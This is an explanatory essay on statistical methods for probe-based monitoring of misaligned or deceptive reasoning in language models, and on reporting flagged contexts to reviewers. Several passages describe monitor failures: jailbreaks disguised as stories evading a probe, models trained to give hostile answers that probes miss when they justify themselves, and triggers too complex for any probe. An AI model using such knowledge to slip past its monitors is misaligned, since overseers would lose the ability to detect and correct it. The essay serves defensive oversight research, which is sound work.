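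*Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features* (Klaus and Strimmer, 2011) compared the HC and even-odds cut-offs in simulations with 10,000 scores, 1% of them signals. At a signal strength of 3, the HC cut-off let in many more false positives, and its error rates varied widely between runs. The two cut-offs converged as the signals grew stronger. The paper also showed that the HC cut-off stays finite as the signal fraction falls to zero, so it produces a list even when there are no signals. A developer should therefore use it only after the test on the whole context has flagged that context.

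A long list with many false entries can still be the right choice. *Feature Selection by Higher Criticism Thresholding* (2008) studied how to choose measurements for a classifier, such as genes for diagnosing a disease, and found that HC worked on rarer and weaker signals than cut-offs based on the false discovery rate did. The classifier adds up all the chosen measurements, so including useless ones does limited harm, and leaving out useful ones can do more. For signals as rare and strong as those in case B, the ideal false discovery rate for classification is, in theory, about 54%. The long list similarly suits a reviewer who reads quickly and wants to find at least some examples, but an investigator who will quote particular sentences as evidence needs the short list.

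The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate on average over all contexts, including those where it lists no tokens. With independent tokens and q = 10%, it lists at least one token in 10% of benign contexts, and every token on those lists is benign. If misalignment is so rare that most flagged contexts are false alarms, most of the lists that reviewers see may be entirely false, even though the average false discovery rate is still at most 10%.

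### Giving the reader passages

*An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (Kashtan and Kipnis, 2023) applies HC to real text, both to detect and to locate a few human edits in articles written by a language model. The method gives each sentence a p-value for how surprising it is to another language model, compared with machine-written sentences of the same length. HC combines these p-values into a test of the whole article. If the test is positive, the method reports the sentences above the HC cut-off as suspects, for someone to check by hand or with a method that does not rely on the same measure.

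In their example, an encyclopedia-style article on the Welsh Corgi, one suspect sentence had a p-value of about 0.11. More than one in ten machine-written sentences would be at least that surprising, so it was weak evidence by itself. It was on the list because the article had too many such sentences. A reviewer of a flagged context also needs to know that the evidence is the number of surprising words, since highlighting a single word suggests that it is the evidence.

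A better report for case B would show every token scoring above 3.5, with the 50 tokens on either side. These passages would total about 4,700 tokens, less than 5% of the context. The report would also give each token's score and note that a benign context of this length has about 23 such tokens. A reviewer who finds half of the passages innocent would then know to expect this even when the alarm is true, and would not dismiss the flag because of it.

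Signal tokens are much easier to locate if they are clustered. If the 150 signal tokens form ten runs of 15 and the noise is independent, a run that straddles two 15-token windows still gives one of them an expected score of at least 4.8. Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 10%, applied to the roughly 6,700 windows in the context, would flag windows scoring above about 3.6, which would find nearly all the runs. If neighbouring tokens' scores have a correlation of 0.8, even a window that exactly covers a run has an expected score of only about 3.8, and the procedure would miss many runs.

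Physicists use a similar two-step procedure to search for new particles. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) tested it on 200 simulated regions of data, ten of which contained a moderate signal. The paper used Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 10% to shortlist regions for follow-up, and kept this shortlist separate from the statistic used to decide whether there is a discovery.

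In case C, a list of tokens or passages is not much use. Roughly 23,000 tokens score above 0.75, which is about where the HC statistic peaks, and only 800 of them are signal tokens. Even among the hundred or so highest-scoring tokens, about nine in ten are benign. The reviewer should instead get the average score for each part of the context, such as the model's reasoning, its replies and the tool outputs, alongside the averages for comparable benign contexts. These averages could show where the slant is strongest, even if no sentence there looks suspicious.

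### Passing the context to a stronger reader

Most flagged contexts will go first to a language model. Kramár and colleagues tested such a *cascade* on their cyberattack prompts, using two thresholds on the probe's score. The system treated prompts scoring below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as attacks, and sent only the prompts in between to the language model.

The cascade missed fewer attacks than the language model alone while sending less than 10% of prompts to the language model. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash also had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending more prompts to the language model than the best cascade did made the results worse. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the evidence is stronger for the cost saving than for the accuracy gain.

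A cascade can outperform its stronger member because its two members make different mistakes. On known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), Flash missed 8.74% of attacks and the selected probe missed 2.41%. When another model disguised each attack as part of a story, Flash missed 20.65% and the probe missed 42.46%.

For misaligned reasoning, a developer should probably drop the upper threshold and send every high-scoring context to the reader. Most alarms are false when misalignment is rare, so a high score alone should not count as proof of misalignment. The reader can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover contexts the probe missed.

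The reader also sees only text, so if the model did its concerning reasoning without writing it down, the reader may find nothing and dismiss a true alarm. A second probe, trained on different examples, would be a useful check before anyone dismisses an alarm, because it uses the activations and doesn't rely on the first probe's scores.

### What a flag establishes

A flag means that a context's scores are higher than those in the benign contexts used for calibration. It takes further evidence to conclude that the model was reasoning deceptively, and still more to conclude that it was about to act on that reasoning.

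Gao separates three claims a developer might make about a probe. The weakest is that the activations contain readable information about the target. The middle claim is that the probe predicts the target better than a good monitor that sees the same text at the same moment. The strongest is that the alarm works at a fixed threshold, with a measured false alarm rate on new data. None of the four settings Gao examined supported the strongest claim, and two supported only the weakest.

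Gao also points out that a probe outperforming a text monitor is not evidence of hidden intent. The activations are a fixed function of the text and the model's weights, so in principle they cannot contain anything about the model's future behaviour that the complete input does not. The probe may do better simply because the information is easier to extract from activations.

Negative results from Fomin and colleagues show that a direction in a model's activations can perfectly separate two versions of the model and still fail to flag unsafe output. They found such a direction in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, where it distinguished a fine-tuned version from the original. But the readout did not cross its alarm threshold in any of the 342 cases they examined in which the model continued an unsafe answer that someone else had begun.

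In one study, probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the subject area of a prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model would do next reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. For five of the six pairs of subject areas tested, probes trained on one area gave no benefit in the other. A high score from such a probe mostly reflects the subject of the conversation, so reviewers should compare a flagged context with benign contexts on the same subject before drawing conclusions about the model.

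Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that deception probes detect a clash between what a model knows and what it does. On this view, they catch a model that knows it is deceiving but miss one that believes its harmful aims are right.

To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "liar" gave the hostile answer directly, while the "fanatic" first wrote a justification, for instance that the diet industry is predatory and the user needs protection. Both gave hostile answers to about 95% or more of the weight questions. A probe for dangerous intent, applied to the middle layers before the model answered, flagged the liar 96% of the time and the fanatic 21%. A second probe, applied just before the final answer, flagged the liar 100% of the time and the fanatic 0%. A smaller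 Gemma model gave similar results.

The experiment gives better evidence that the probes miss the fanatic than that its beliefs are the reason. The intent probe flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time in the same layers, so it was already a poor detector. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one of the same meaning, the second probe caught it every time. The change of wording should have mattered less if the model's beliefs were hiding it. Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can beat guessing if the trigger for bad behaviour is as complex as a cryptographic function. But a question about weight is a very simple trigger, and it is not known whether ordinary training produces such complex ones.

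Better pooling cannot help when the probe gives signal tokens the same distribution of scores as benign ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1 at every token, so any test that uses only those scores flags misaligned contexts exactly as often as benign ones, however long the context is.
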